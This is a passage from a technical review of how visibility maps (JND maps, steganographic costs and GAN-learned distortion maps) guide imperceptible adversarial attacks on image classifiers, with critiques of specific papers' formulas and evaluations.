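3. Divide each squared value by the largest one in the image, and multiply the result by the original perturbation.
4. Leave the new perturbation alone where it is at least ε/2, and cut it to a quarter of its size everywhere else.

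If $r_i$ is the JND of a pixel divided by the largest JND in the image, an FGSM change of size ε becomes

$$|\delta_i| = \begin{cases} \varepsilon\, r_i^2 & r_i^2 \ge 1/2 \\ \varepsilon\, r_i^2 / 4 & r_i^2 < 1/2 \end{cases}$$

The printed rule compares the signed perturbation with ε/2, which would cut every darkening change to a quarter. Zhang and colleagues presumably mean the perturbation's absolute value, so the rule is written that way here.

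Suppose ε is 0.2, or 51 levels out of 255, and the largest JND in a photograph is 24 levels.

| JND of the pixel (levels) | Change after AdvJND (levels) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 |
| 12 | 3.2 |
| 18 | 28.7 |
| 24 | 51 |

The smooth pixels change far less than they could, while the busiest ones change by more than twice their threshold. If the photograph instead shows fog and its largest JND is only 6 levels, the pixel with that JND still changes by 51 levels, because step 3 always gives the full ε to the pixel with the highest value. The map determines how the perturbation is distributed across the pixels, but its size depends only on ε. Despite its name, AdvJND therefore does not guarantee that any change is below the just-noticeable difference.

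Zhang and colleagues say they discard the absolute values because the squared JNDs are around 0.001, and perturbations that small would rarely fool the classifier. But the squaring causes much of this problem. The square root of 0.001 is about 0.03, or 8 levels out of 255, and the classifier that mislabelled the robin in the first section did so after changes of at most 4 levels. An attack that used the original JNDs as limits might well have worked, though they do not report trying one.

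As printed, the iterated version of the algorithm recomputes the JND map from the altered image at every round. Noise the attack adds in one round can then count as texture in the next and raise the threshold there.

They tested AdvJND on FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. The table gives the share of images the classifier got wrong with ε = 0.2, including those it already got wrong without an attack.

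| | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 7.7% | 16.6% | 2.2% |
| FGSM | 87.1% | 91.0% | 56.4% |
| FGSM with JND | 70.5% | 90.8% | 41.5% |
| I-FGSM | 94.3% | 92.5% | 98.7% |
| I-FGSM with JND | 83.4% | 92.5% | 97.6% |

Adding the JND map to I-FGSM barely lowers the attack's success rate on photographs, but lowers it by about 11 percentage points on FashionMNIST. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the plain backgrounds and simple textures of the clothing images, which leave few places to hide a perturbation. In a separate comparison with ε = 0.08, I-FGSM with JND succeeded on 97.5% of images and took 0.7 seconds per image. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation, succeeded on 96.4% and took 1.41 seconds.

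There is much less evidence on image quality. Zhang and colleagues show example images but give no SSIM or other quality scores, and they did not test the images with observers. In the examples, the sky and other smooth backgrounds look cleaner with the JND map. Zhang and colleagues judge that images from I-FGSM with JND at ε = 0.2 look similar to those from plain I-FGSM at ε = 0.01, and report that the JND version succeeds more often. If independent observers agreed that the images look similar, this would be a strong result, because it compares success at roughly equal visibility.

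### JND maps in watermarking

Better measurements come from image watermarking, which hides a mark that software can later read. Like an attacker, a watermark designer wants a perturbation that affects a neural network but that viewers don't notice. Many recent systems, including the one in *Beyond Bit Matching* (2026), multiply the watermark by a JND map.

*Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combines a fixed JND map with a discriminator, a network trained to tell watermarked images from originals. Its visibility scores come from a separate model trained on user-study data, where a score of 1 means that 75% of observers would notice the difference. The full system scored 0.44. The score rose to 0.96 without the discriminator and to 1.34 without the map, so removing the fixed map increased visibility more than removing the learned discriminator. The comparison is not quite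 even, because the map also makes the watermark weaker overall. Without the map, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) fell from 47.0 to 43.1 decibels, which means a larger average change.

*CASIAL* (2026) controls for this. Its watermarks had nearly the same PSNR with and without a JND map, 40.82 and 40.79 decibels, but the map lowered LPIPS from 0.0202 to 0.0074 and raised SSIM from 0.9673 to 0.9779, so the gain must come mostly from where the map places the changes. *Mask Image Watermarking* (2025) held PSNR and SSIM roughly constant and found that a JND map removed visible artefacts more effectively than training with a GAN loss or an LPIPS penalty.

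Souček and colleagues multiply the map by a global strength of 0.2, and Fernandez and colleagues by 3, although their maps have different scales. These systems therefore don't treat the map's values as absolute thresholds either. In one example, Fernandez and colleagues compared their map with a uniform limit of 4 levels. The image made with the map had a largest change of 23 levels and a worse PSNR (34.4 dB against 36.4 dB), but they found its perturbation much harder to see than that of the uniform limit, which left marks in the sea and sky.

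### Costs from steganography

A steganographer can usually choose among many pixels when hiding a message. A cost map guides the choice by giving $w_i(\ell)$, the cost of changing pixel i by ℓ levels. A high cost means that the change is easy to detect. Leaving a pixel alone costs nothing, and larger changes cost more. The total is

$$D(\ell) = \sum_i w_i(\ell_i)$$

This cost is additive, which means that the amount each pixel change adds does not depend on changes to the pixels around it. Luo and colleagues' distance relies on the same simplification.

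Steganographic costs are designed with a machine detector in mind, and *Adaptive Spatial Steganography Based on Probability-Controlled Adversarial Examples* (2018) states that their purpose is to evaluate the statistical impact of a change. The costs often agree with human vision, since both people and statistical tests have trouble detecting changes in regions where pixel values are hard to predict, but the two disagree on plain surfaces. Software that compares exact values can easily detect a one-level change to a single pixel in a perfectly uniform area, yet that change is well below the 3 levels that the JND map allows on mid-grey.

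HILL, which *A new cost function for spatial image steganography* (2014) introduced, computes its costs with three filters:

$$w = \frac{1}{|I * F| * L_1} * L_2, \qquad F = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 2 & -4 & 2 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The symbol ∗ means sliding a filter over the image I. The high-pass filter F responds to fine detail that the neighbouring pixels do not predict. Every row and column of F sums to zero, so the response is zero on a flat surface, on a steady ramp, and on any exactly horizontal or vertical edge. $L_1$ then averages the size of the response over 3 × 3 pixels. Taking the reciprocal gives detailed areas a low cost, and $L_2$ averages these costs over 15 × 15 pixels.

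Like the σ-map, HILL therefore protects edges aligned with the axes, but it does not count gentle shading as texture. Its filters together reach 9 pixels in every direction, so its value at each pixel depends on a 19 × 19 neighbourhood, whereas the σ-map uses only five pixels.

HILL averages after taking the reciprocal, not before, so high costs dominate the average. The smooth region beside an edge therefore keeps a fairly high cost, whereas a standard deviation over a larger window would make it look safe to change. For example, suppose that sky pixels cost 1 before the final averaging and foliage pixels cost 0.02. Deep inside the foliage, the final cost is 0.02. Where half the window is sky, it is 0.51, about 25 times as high as in the foliage and half as high as in open sky. HILL thus steers changes away from the boundary and into the middle of large textured regions.

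This requires no training and addresses part of *GreedyFool*'s objection to small patches, although GANs can also learn steganographic costs. The rest of the objection still applies because HILL detects detail with a 3 × 3 filter, so it treats wide vertical stripes as flat, and it cannot distinguish a cat's eye from a leaf.

MiPOD, the method in *Content-Adaptive Steganography by Minimizing Statistical Detectability*, derives its cost from a statistical model. It first removes the predictable part of the image and estimates the variance $\sigma_i^2$ of what remains around each pixel. (This σ is a standard deviation, and is unrelated to Croce and Hein's map.) The model treats the remainder at pixel i as a normal distribution with an average of zero. Changing the pixel by $\ell_i$ shifts that average to $\ell_i$, and the detector has to tell the two distributions apart. The cost is

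$$w_i(\ell_i) = \frac{\ell_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

In MiPOD, a change of 2 levels where the local standard deviation is 2 gets a score of 1, the same as a change of 20 where the standard deviation is 20. The allowed change grows in proportion to the local spread, as it does in Luo and colleagues' formula. But MiPOD squares the change, so in a region of constant variance, one change of 50 levels scores fifty times as high as fifty changes of one level, whereas Luo and colleagues' formula scores them the same.

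### Scoring adversarial images by steganographic cost

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, applied these costs to the last step of an attack. Most attacks produce fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file cannot store, and simple rounding can destroy a weak perturbation. Bonnet and colleagues let each pixel take one of a few whole numbers near its fractional value. They then looked for the combination with the lowest total cost that the classifier would still get wrong:

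$$\min_{\ell} \; D(\ell) + \lambda L(\ell)$$

Here L is negative when the attack succeeds, and λ sets how much success matters compared with cost. They approximated L as linear near the attacked image, which let them solve for each pixel separately. They then searched over λ to find the smallest value at which the real classifier still failed.

They also tried GINA, which drops the assumption that changes are independent. It divides the pixels and colour channels into 12 groups and handles them in turn. If a change goes in the same direction as the changes already made nearby, GINA reduces the penalty for that change to one ninth.

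Bonnet and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the classifier EfficientNet-b0 and an attack that minimises ℓ2. They tried to detect the altered images with SCRMQ1, which feeds hand-designed statistics into a linear classifier, and with SRNet, a deep network. They set both detectors to raise a false alarm on 5% of clean images. The baseline rounds each value to one of two options to keep the ℓ2 norm low, while the methods in the other rows have four options for each value.

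| Rounding method | Attack success | Average ℓ2 | Caught by SCRMQ1 | Caught by SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ℓ2 (baseline) | 88.0% | 84 | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| HILL | 88.8% | 105 | 72.4% | 85.5% |
| MiPOD | 88.2% | 114 | 72% | 82.6% |
| GINA | 88.2% | 232 | 3.8% | 20.7% |

The attack succeeded about equally often each time. Detection fell as the ℓ2 norm, the usual measure of perturbation size, rose. HILL and MiPOD helped only a little. Most of the improvement came with GINA, which brought SCRMQ1's detection rate down to roughly its false alarm rate. These detectors seem to respond more to how neighbouring changes fit together than to which pixels change. Something similar may be true of people, since Croce and Hein suspected that opposite changes to neighbouring pixels made their σ-PGD attack more visible.

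The chance of fooling both the classifier and SRNet rose from 5.9% with the baseline to 69.9% with GINA. In their text, Bonnet and colleagues attribute the higher figure to GINA with two choices for each value, but their results give about 49% for that setting and 69.9% for four choices.

The detectors had been trained only on FGSM images, and Bonnet and colleagues left retraining them on the new perturbations for later work. A defender who expected GINA would probably catch more than 20.7% of its images.

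Bonnet and colleagues say that the distortion remains imperceptible, based on their own inspection, and show two of the most distorted examples. This is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the costs match human vision. Each photograph contains 150,528 colour values, so an ℓ2 norm of 232 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of only 0.6 levels out of 255. Most ways of distributing such a small perturbation would probably be invisible.

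## Distortion maps learned by a generative adversarial network

HILL and MiPOD, the fixed distortion measures from steganography, depend on their designers' assumptions about which features a detector will use. In 2017, steganographers began training GANs whose generator produces a distortion map and whose discriminator is the detector. *GreedyFool* later trained a distortion map for adversarial attacks in much the same way.

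### Learning where to hide a message

The first of these systems was ASDL-GAN. Its generator takes a cover image (the original, in steganography) and gives each pixel a probability p of changing by one level. A simulator then uses random numbers to alter the image according to these probabilities. The discriminator is XuNet, a network for steganalysis (the detection of hidden messages), which is trained to distinguish the altered image from the cover. A high p means that a change to that pixel is hard to detect, at least by XuNet.

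Yang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial Image Steganography Based on Generative Adversarial Network*, kept this arrangement in their own system, UT-GAN, but replaced the simulator and the generator. The simulator draws a number n between 0 and 1 for each pixel. It lowers the pixel by one level if n is below p/2, raises it by one level if n is above 1 − p/2, and otherwise leaves it alone. This rule is a staircase, flat everywhere except at two sudden jumps. The generator learns by following slopes back from the discriminator's output, and a flat step has no slope to follow. ASDL-GAN approximates the staircase with a small extra network, which needs up to a million training iterations of its own. UT-GAN uses a formula instead:

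$$m = -\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\big(s(p - 2n)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\big(s(p - 2(1-n))\big)$$

Here m is the change to the pixel, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. With s set to 1,000, the formula almost reproduces the staircase but replaces each jump with a steep slope.

UT-GAN's generator is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again, with direct links between stages of the same size. It shrinks a 512 × 512 image to 2 × 2, so each probability can depend on the whole picture as well as on fine detail. Its loss has two terms:

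$$L_G = -\alpha L_D + \beta\,(C - HWQ)^2$$

$L_D$ is the discriminator's loss, so the first term rewards the generator when the discriminator errs. In the second term, H and W are the image's height and width, Q is the required message length in bits per pixel, and C is the number of bits that the changes can carry:

$$C = \sum_i \Big[ -p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{2} - (1-p_i)\log_2(1-p_i) \Big]$$

Without the second term, the generator could set every p to zero, leaving the discriminator nothing to detect. Yang and colleagues set α to 1 and β to only $10^{-7}$, but the squared term is large. At 0.4 bits per pixel, a 512 × 512 image has to carry about 104,858 bits. Changing nothing would add a penalty of about 1,100, and falling 1% short would add about 0.11, compared with a loss of 0.69 per image for a discriminator with chance-level accuracy. The message length is therefore nearly fixed. If the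 generator spread the changes evenly, p would be about 0.06 at every pixel, and training shifts this probability towards the pixels where XuNet detects changes least reliably.

Because every image must carry the same quota of bits, the probabilities are relative to the image. The pixels in a photograph of fog need probabilities as high overall as those in a photograph of a forest, even though changes are hard to hide anywhere in the fog.

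After training, the steganographer converts each probability into a cost and uses it as they would use a cost from HILL:

$$w = \ln\Big(\frac{1}{p/2} - 2\Big)$$

A pixel's cost is 0.69 at p = 0.5 (the highest value UT-GAN allows), 3.4 at p = 0.06, and 7.6 at p = 0.001. Yang and colleagues print the formula with p in place of p/2, which would make the cost minus infinity at p = 0.5. Later work uses p/2.

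Training UT-GAN took 41.6 hours on one graphics card, compared with 148.8 hours for ASDL-GAN. HILL needs no training. ASDL-GAN's changes were easier to detect than those of S-UNIWARD, a hand-crafted distortion function, while UT-GAN's were slightly harder to detect than S-UNIWARD's.

### Three images and two losses

GreedyFool's generator turns a photograph x into a map ϱ with one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A high value means that a change would be noticeable. Training uses the map to make one noisy copy of the photograph, and makes a second without it:

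$$x' = \mathrm{Clip}\big((1-\varrho)\cdot n + x\big), \qquad x'' = x + n$$

The noise n is drawn uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255, and Clip keeps the result within the valid range. In the partly noisy copy x′, the map suppresses the noise where ϱ is high. A pixel with ϱ = 0.9 can change by at most 0.8 levels out of 255, one with ϱ = 0.5 by 4 levels, and one with ϱ = 0.1 by 7.2 levels. The fully noisy copy x″ has the same noise at full strength everywhere.

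The discriminator D receives all three images and outputs the probability that an image is clean. Its loss is

$$L_D = -\big[\,2\log D(x) + \log(1 - D(x')) + \log(1 - D(x''))\,\big]$$

The first term is low when the discriminator classifies the clean photograph correctly, and the other two are low when it classifies the noisy copies correctly. The factor of 2 balances one clean image against two noisy ones.

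*GreedyFool* includes the fully noisy copy to make training more stable. If the generator starts out with ϱ close to 1 everywhere, the partly noisy copy is almost identical to the clean photograph. The discriminator then receives nearly the same image twice with opposite labels, and can learn very little about noise from the pair. The fully noisy copy always contains noise to detect, whatever the generator does.

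The generator's loss is

$$L_G = -\log D(x') + \lambda|\varrho|$$

with λ = $10^{-5}$. The first term falls as the discriminator becomes more inclined to accept the partly noisy copy as clean. On its own, this term would push ϱ towards 1 everywhere, because the copy that most resembles a clean photograph is one with no noise in it. The map would then give every pixel the same value and be useless for choosing between them. The second term penalises high values. It pulls ϱ down wherever noise makes little difference to the discriminator, and ϱ stays high where noise would give the copy away.

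UT-GAN fixes the amount of change to each image, whereas GreedyFool's loss weighs the amount of change against detection by the discriminator. A photograph of fog can therefore keep high values of ϱ everywhere if the discriminator detects noise in every part of it. In principle, this makes values of ϱ comparable between images, unlike UT-GAN's probabilities. GreedyFool's attack doesn't use this comparability, because it ranks pixels within each image.

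The supplement to *GreedyFool* describes fairly ordinary networks. The generator has two blocks that shrink the image, two residual blocks (which add a correction to their input) and two blocks that enlarge it. It ends with a tanh function, whose output runs from −1 to 1, so a further step must rescale it to between 0 and 1. The discriminator is an Inception V3, originally designed for image classification, for ImageNet photographs and an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10. Training takes 45 passes through either dataset.

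### How much the penalty weighs

The effect of λ depends on whether |ϱ| is the sum of all the values in the map or their average. GreedyFool attacks images of 299 × 299 pixels, or 89,401 in all. The penalty is therefore at most 89,401 × $10^{-5}$, or about 0.89, if |ϱ| is a sum, and at most $10^{-5}$ if it is an average.

Neither the paper nor its supplement specifies which it is or gives the size of the training images. The *GreedyFool* code comes with instructions for running the attack but not for training the GAN. One of the paper's reviewers for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, assumed the same notation in another formula meant a sum and asked for clarification.

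Comparing the penalty with −log D also suggests that the penalty is a sum. Suppose the discriminator always classifies the fully noisy copy correctly, and ϱ is 1 everywhere. The clean photograph and the partly noisy copy are then identical, so D must have the same value for both. D = 2/3 minimises the relevant part of the discriminator's loss, −[2 log D + log(1 − D)]. The first term of the generator's loss is therefore −log(2/3), or 0.41, and the total with a summed penalty is 1.30.

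If the generator switched to ϱ = 0 everywhere, the penalty would disappear but the discriminator's output D(x′) would drop. The loss would still fall as long as −log D(x′) stayed below 1.30, which requires D(x′) to be above 0.27. The next table repeats this calculation for other settings.

| How the penalty is computed | Largest penalty | Full noise lowers the loss if D(x′) is above |
|---|---|---|
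| Sum, 299 × 299, λ = $10^{-6}$ | 0.089 | 0.61 |
| Sum, 299 × 299, λ = $10^{-5}$ | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Sum, 299 × 299, λ = $10^{-4}$ | 8.9 | 0.00009 |
| Sum, 32 × 32, λ = $10^{-5}$ | 0.010 | 0.66 |
| Average, any size, λ = $10^{-5}$ | 0.00001 | 0.66666 |

If |ϱ| were an average, training would hardly push the generator away from ϱ = 1, because even a tiny increase in the chance of detection by the discriminator would outweigh the whole penalty. The maps in the supplement vary clearly from pixel to pixel, so |ϱ| is probably a sum. This calculation is only a rough guide because it holds the discriminator fixed while the map changes, whereas in training each changes in response to the other.

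The table also suggests that the map is sensitive to λ. At ten times the default, the generator could add full noise to a photograph even when the discriminator is almost certain to detect it. At a tenth of the default, the generator would have to leave out most of the noise. *GreedyFool* reports results only for λ = $10^{-5}$ and noise of up to 8 levels, so it is unclear how much the map would change with other settings.

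A summed penalty also depends on image size. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the same λ gives the penalty about 1/87 of the weight it has at 299 × 299. If the CIFAR-10 generator trained on 32 × 32 images with the default λ, its maps would probably be much closer to 1 than the ImageNet maps.

The supplement describes one test on unfamiliar data, in which the ImageNet generator produced maps for resized CIFAR-10 images. The attack changed 6.01 pixels on average, compared with 5.98 when the generator had trained on CIFAR-10, and the median was 4 in both cases. This partly answers another objection from the *GreedyFool* reviews, that a GAN needs extra computation and access to training data while the σ-map needs only the image. An attacker could apparently train the GAN once and reuse it. But the test compares only the number of changed pixels, which does not measure how visible the changes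 are.

### Content or texture

*GreedyFool* argues that the σ-map may ignore the content and meaning of an image, and presents the learned map as the remedy. Content could influence the learned map through the information available to the generator and through the feedback it gets from the discriminator.

The generator uses a larger area around each pixel than any of the fixed maps do. The supplement gives no filter sizes, but with the common choice of 3 × 3 filters, two per residual block, the value at each pixel would depend on a square about 45 pixels wide, compared with 19 for HILL. A square that size could contain a cat's eye, but probably not the whole cat, in a 299-pixel photograph. UT-GAN's generator can use far more of the image because it shrinks the image much further.

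The discriminator's task is less favourable to the claim. It has to detect faint random noise in a photograph, which it can do without recognising anything in the picture. Noise stands out on any smooth surface, whether a forehead or a wall. The map would treat a cat's eyes differently from equally contrasting leaves only if noise on the eyes were easier or harder for the discriminator to detect. That could happen, since a large network might learn what a clean eye normally looks like. But people notice changes near the eyes partly because eyes attract their attention, and nothing in the training imitates that.

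The supplement's evidence is mainly example maps beside σ-maps. According to *GreedyFool*, they show that the learned map concentrates on texture and the foreground and leaves out relatively smooth backgrounds. The σ-map gives a value above zero to any region that isn't perfectly smooth, which allows small changes in a nearly clear sky. The learned map looks like a real improvement, but producing it doesn't require any understanding of content. In most photographs the foreground is in focus and detailed, while the background is often blurred, so a map that responded only to texture would also pick out the foreground.

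A better test would separate texture from content, for example with photographs of a plain white plate on gravel. A map based on texture would direct changes to the gravel, while a map that favoured the foreground would direct them to the plate. Another test could compare regions with similar local statistics but different meanings, such as eyes and leaves. *GreedyFool* includes neither test. It compares attacks that use the two maps, but by the number of changed pixels and by machine detectability, which don't show whether content made the difference.

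The example maps are also hard to interpret because the scale seems to reverse. In the paper, a high ϱ means that a change is noticeable, and the attack avoids those pixels. But the supplement says that only a few pixels in the maps have large values, and that using the maps directly would confine the attack to those pixels, so high values there must mean that a change is well hidden. The illustrations may show 1 − ϱ. If so, ϱ is high almost everywhere, and the discriminator's term outweighs the penalty across most of a typical photograph.

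### What the discriminator cannot detect

This training uses no human judgement, so ϱ shows where a particular discriminator has trouble detecting noise. Like the steganographic detectors, this discriminator may use clues that people cannot see. For example, the noise can take fractional values, which do not occur in ordinary image files. The published formulas do not include a rounding step. Unless the training code rounds the noisy copies, a discriminator could in principle detect noise from fractional values alone, even in dense foliage where no person would see it.

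The training noise also never exceeds 8 levels, while GreedyFool's main tests allow the attack to change a value by up to 10, 100 or 255 levels. Suppose neighbouring pixels differ by about 20 levels in a patch of gravel and by about 100 in a patch of foliage. Noise of 8 levels might be undetectable in both, so both could have a ϱ close to zero. A change of 100 levels would probably stand out in the gravel but not in the foliage, and the training doesn't teach the generator to distinguish between the two patches. The σ-map is higher for the foliage because it keeps rising with the local variation.

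The changes made in training also differ in pattern from those made by a sparse attack. In training, noise covers the whole photograph, and the discriminator produces a single output for it, which the noise at one pixel out of 89,401 hardly affects. The generator can still learn where noise is hard to detect, because it applies the same filters everywhere, so evidence about similar patches accumulates over many photographs. But that evidence is about diffuse noise, whereas a sparse attack leaves isolated specks, coloured to mislead a classifier. A texture that hides diffuse noise may not hide a speck.

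These differences may matter less if the attack needs only a rough ranking of the pixels. Smooth regions are bad places for both faint noise and large specks, so any map that identifies those regions will help. But the ranking is least reliable among the busy pixels, where the attack makes most of its choices.

### Maps trained on human judgements

Research on image compression offers another source of training data. In *Rethinking and Conceptualizing Just Noticeable Difference Estimation by Residual Learning* (2024), Jiang, Liu and colleagues object that fixed JND maps model several masking effects separately and then combine them, although nobody understands human vision well enough to do this accurately. They instead define the JND map as the difference between the original image and the most degraded version that still looks the same.

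This definition gives a simple way to collect training data from people. Observers look at increasingly compressed versions of a photograph and report when they first see a difference. The change at each pixel just before that point becomes the target for the map. A network can then learn to predict the target from the original photograph, as in *DDJND* (Wang, Li and Xie, 2025), whose loss includes the squared difference between the predicted map and a ground-truth map. GreedyFool trains without a ground-truth map and relies on the discriminator's output instead.

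A target of this kind records how much compression changed each part of the image, which may be well below what people would tolerate outside the regions where they first notice a difference. In *Localization of Just Noticeable Difference for Image Compression* (2023), each of 300 photographs received an average of 43 threshold ratings and 129 marks showing where people first saw the compression, because the difference was visible only in certain regions. Suppose observers first notice a change on a face, where compression has altered the pixels by 4 levels, while the leaves behind it have changed by 12. The difference map then records 12 for the leaves, even though they might have hidden a change of 30.

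The type of distortion also matters. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *The First Comprehensive Dataset with Multiple Distortion Types for Visual Just-Noticeable Differences*, point out that earlier datasets cover only compression, so models trained on them don't suit other distortions. Their dataset has 1,642 JND maps for 106 photographs and covers 25 types of distortion. It is a better starting point for an attacker, but adversarial perturbations vary with the classifier and the attack, and a sparse attack's specks look little like blur or compression blocks. Even a map learned from human judgements could mislead an attacker if people judged a different type of distortion.

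Some recent systems do not produce pixel maps. *SG-JND* (2024) predicts a single threshold for the whole image, on the grounds that models assessing each pixel separately may not reflect when people notice a change. Its inputs include semantic features, which describe what the picture contains. Human thresholds determine whether these features help. A single threshold could limit the total distortion in an attack, but it could not show the attacker where to put the distortion.

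The term JND does not always refer to people. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features*, predict the largest distortion of a network's internal features that leaves its output nearly unchanged. Their loss is

$$L = \lambda_t\, D_t(f + G(f), f) - M(G(f))$$

where f is the features, G(f) is the predicted distortion, $D_t$ measures how much the network's output changes, and M measures the size of the distortion. The structure resembles GreedyFool's loss, in which one term penalises detection and the other encourages more noise. But a network's tolerance can be a poor guide to human vision, as adversarial examples themselves demonstrate.

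### Networks that generate the perturbation

A third *GreedyFool* reviewer considered its GAN almost the same as earlier GANs that generate adversarial examples. The discriminators have similar tasks, but the earlier generators produce the changed pixels themselves, while *GreedyFool*'s generator produces a distortion map and a separate attack makes the changes.

PS-GAN, from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches*, is an example. It starts with a small picture such as a hand-drawn scrawl, alters it, and places it on a photograph of a traffic sign. The patch measures 16 × 16 pixels in a 128 × 128 image, or about 1.6% of the area. The generator minimises three terms:

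$$L_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda L_{\text{patch}} + \gamma L_{\text{adv}}$$

The GAN term is low when the discriminator cannot distinguish the patched sign from the original sign. The patch term is the squared difference between the altered scrawl and the original scrawl. The adversarial term is low when the attacked classifier assigns the correct label a low probability. A separate method chooses the position of the patch by finding the regions that most affect a classifier's decision.

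The terms conflict. As training went on, the patches became both more effective and more distorted. In one illustration, the classifier was right 85.6% of the time with the original scrawl, but only 1.5% of the time with the most altered version.

The "perceptual sensitivity" in PS-GAN's name refers to the attacked network's sensitivity, not a person's. PS-GAN also differs from GreedyFool in its aim, since a scrawl on a traffic sign can be easy to see as long as people think it is harmless graffiti. A discriminator may suit this aim better than a distortion map, because it can compare a whole patch with its surroundings, while a map scores each pixel before the attacker has decided what to put there.

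PS-GAN is less flexible because it trains against a particular classifier, though it can then produce patches instantly without further access to that classifier. GreedyFool's map doesn't depend on a classifier, so an attacker can use the same map against any classifier, but has to run a new search for each image.

### A second reference image

Since ASDL-GAN, steganographers have mostly tried to improve the learned map by changing the networks. A stronger discriminator should make the generator hide its changes better, but if it detects them too easily, its output gives the generator no useful gradient. *GIFDL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an intermediate solution, GMAN, which trains the generator against several detectors and adjusts them according to their performance. Two detectors worked better than one or three.

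Wang and colleagues change what the discriminator compares. They hide messages in pictures from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. One of its settings controls how closely the picture follows the text, and raising it from 7.5000 to 7.5001 gives a picture that looks the same but differs slightly in pixel values. The differences lie mostly in complex textures, where steganographers already prefer to make changes. Wang and colleagues generate ten such variants for each cover image and call them fluctuation images.

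GIFDL's generator produces a map of change probabilities, as UT-GAN's does. GIFDL has two discriminators, one that compares the altered image with the cover and one that compares it with a randomly chosen variant. The generator's loss includes both discriminators' outputs and a term for message length. Each training step updates only the weaker discriminator, which prevents either from becoming too strong for the generator to learn from.

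The variants show the generator how the picture could plausibly differ. They help only if they are close to the cover. A tiny change in the setting sometimes alters the picture's content, and the generator then treats the altered region as a good place to hide the message, even if it is smooth. Wang and colleagues therefore discard any variant whose average squared difference from the cover exceeds a threshold. The variants brought almost no benefit without this filter. When it was applied, and with a different type of detector for each comparison, the hidden messages were harder to detect than those from GMAN.

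Both discriminators are still steganalysis networks, and the changes are only one level in size. The method also needs a generative model that can produce near-copies of an image. An attacker who starts with a single ordinary photograph has no near-copies to compare it with.

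## How a visibility map steers an attack

A visibility map shows where changes are hard to see, but not which changes would fool a classifier. Most attacks get that information from the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would advance the attack. The attacker then has to combine the map with the gradient.

*Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026) distinguishes between the changes an attack may make and the places where it prefers to make them. A map can control either. Croce and Hein's σ-PGD uses the σ-map to limit how much each pixel may change. Luo and colleagues divide the gradient by sensitivity, and GreedyFool multiplies it by a weight between 0 and 1, so both attacks use the map mainly to set preferences.

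### Ranking pixels by priority

Luo and colleagues want the classifier to choose a particular wrong class t. Their attack increases the gap between the probability of that class and the highest probability of any other:

$$\mathrm{Gap} = P_t - \max_{i \neq t} P_i$$

They replace the maximum with a smooth approximation so that the gap has a gradient everywhere. The perturbation priority of a pixel is that gradient divided by the pixel's sensitivity, where a high sensitivity means that a change is noticeable:

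$$\mathrm{Priority}(x_i) = \frac{\nabla_{x_i} \mathrm{Gap}}{\mathrm{Sen}(x_i)}$$

The division follows from their additive distance D. Changing a pixel by a small amount δ raises the gap by about δ times the gradient, and adds δ times the sensitivity to D. The priority is therefore the progress the attack makes per unit of visible distortion. The attack repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the priority of every pixel.
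2. Choose the m pixels with the highest priorities.
3. Change each of them by a small fixed amount.
4. Recalculate D, and continue if it is still below the limit $D_{\max}$.

In Luo and colleagues' experiments, m is 20 and the fixed amount is 0.01, or about 2.5 levels out of 255. The procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best-looking step each time without planning ahead. They chose it because checking every combination of pixels would take too long. Even in an image of 100 pixels, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten.

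The attack keeps widening the gap until D reaches the visibility limit, even after the label changes. The wider gap helps the wrong label survive compression or noise.

The printed formula mishandles pixels that the attack should darken. Their gradients are negative, so they would rank near the bottom however useful they were. The attack presumably uses the gradient's absolute value in the ranking and its sign to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel.

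A high priority also doesn't limit how much a single pixel can change. If the gradients never changed, the best attack within a given budget for D would change only the pixel with the highest priority until it turned black or white. The perturbation spreads out only because the attack changes m pixels at a time and the gradients shift as the image changes.

In 2020, Liu, Zhao and colleagues published an unrelated black-box attack also called *GreedyFool*. It keeps the ratio but needs no gradient. It changes a pixel, measures how far the classifier's confidence in the true class falls, and divides that fall by a visibility score. The score combines local standard deviation with a JND formula for background brightness, and a change in green counts about five times as much as the same change in blue.

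### Limiting each pixel

Croce and Hein use the σ-map in two attacks. One is based on CornerSearch, a black-box attack that starts by testing changes to one pixel at a time. Without a map, CornerSearch tries eight versions of each pixel, with every colour channel at either its minimum or maximum. With the σ-map, the attack is called σ-CornerSearch and tries only the brightest and darkest versions that the map allows. For a photograph of 50,176 pixels, this reduces the number of trial images from 401,408 to 100,352.

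CornerSearch then sorts the one-pixel changes by how far each moves the classifier towards another class. It draws k changes at random from the top N and applies them together. The i-th change on the list has probability

$$P(i) = \frac{2N - 2i + 1}{N^2}$$

so with N = 100, each draw is 199 times as likely to produce the first change as the last. If none of the combinations changes the label, the attack increases k. Random draws prevent it from getting stuck with a bad early choice, as a greedy attack can. The map affects the ranking only indirectly. A pixel that can barely change will usually have little effect on the classifier, so it falls down the list.

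σ-PGD is a white-box attack, and the attacker sets k in advance. Each round takes a gradient step and then finds the nearest image that obeys the limits, an operation called projection:

$$z = x^{(t)} + \eta\, \frac{\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|_1}, \qquad x^{(t+1)} = P(z)$$

Here L is the classifier's loss on the correct label, and η is the total size of the step, summed over all pixel values.

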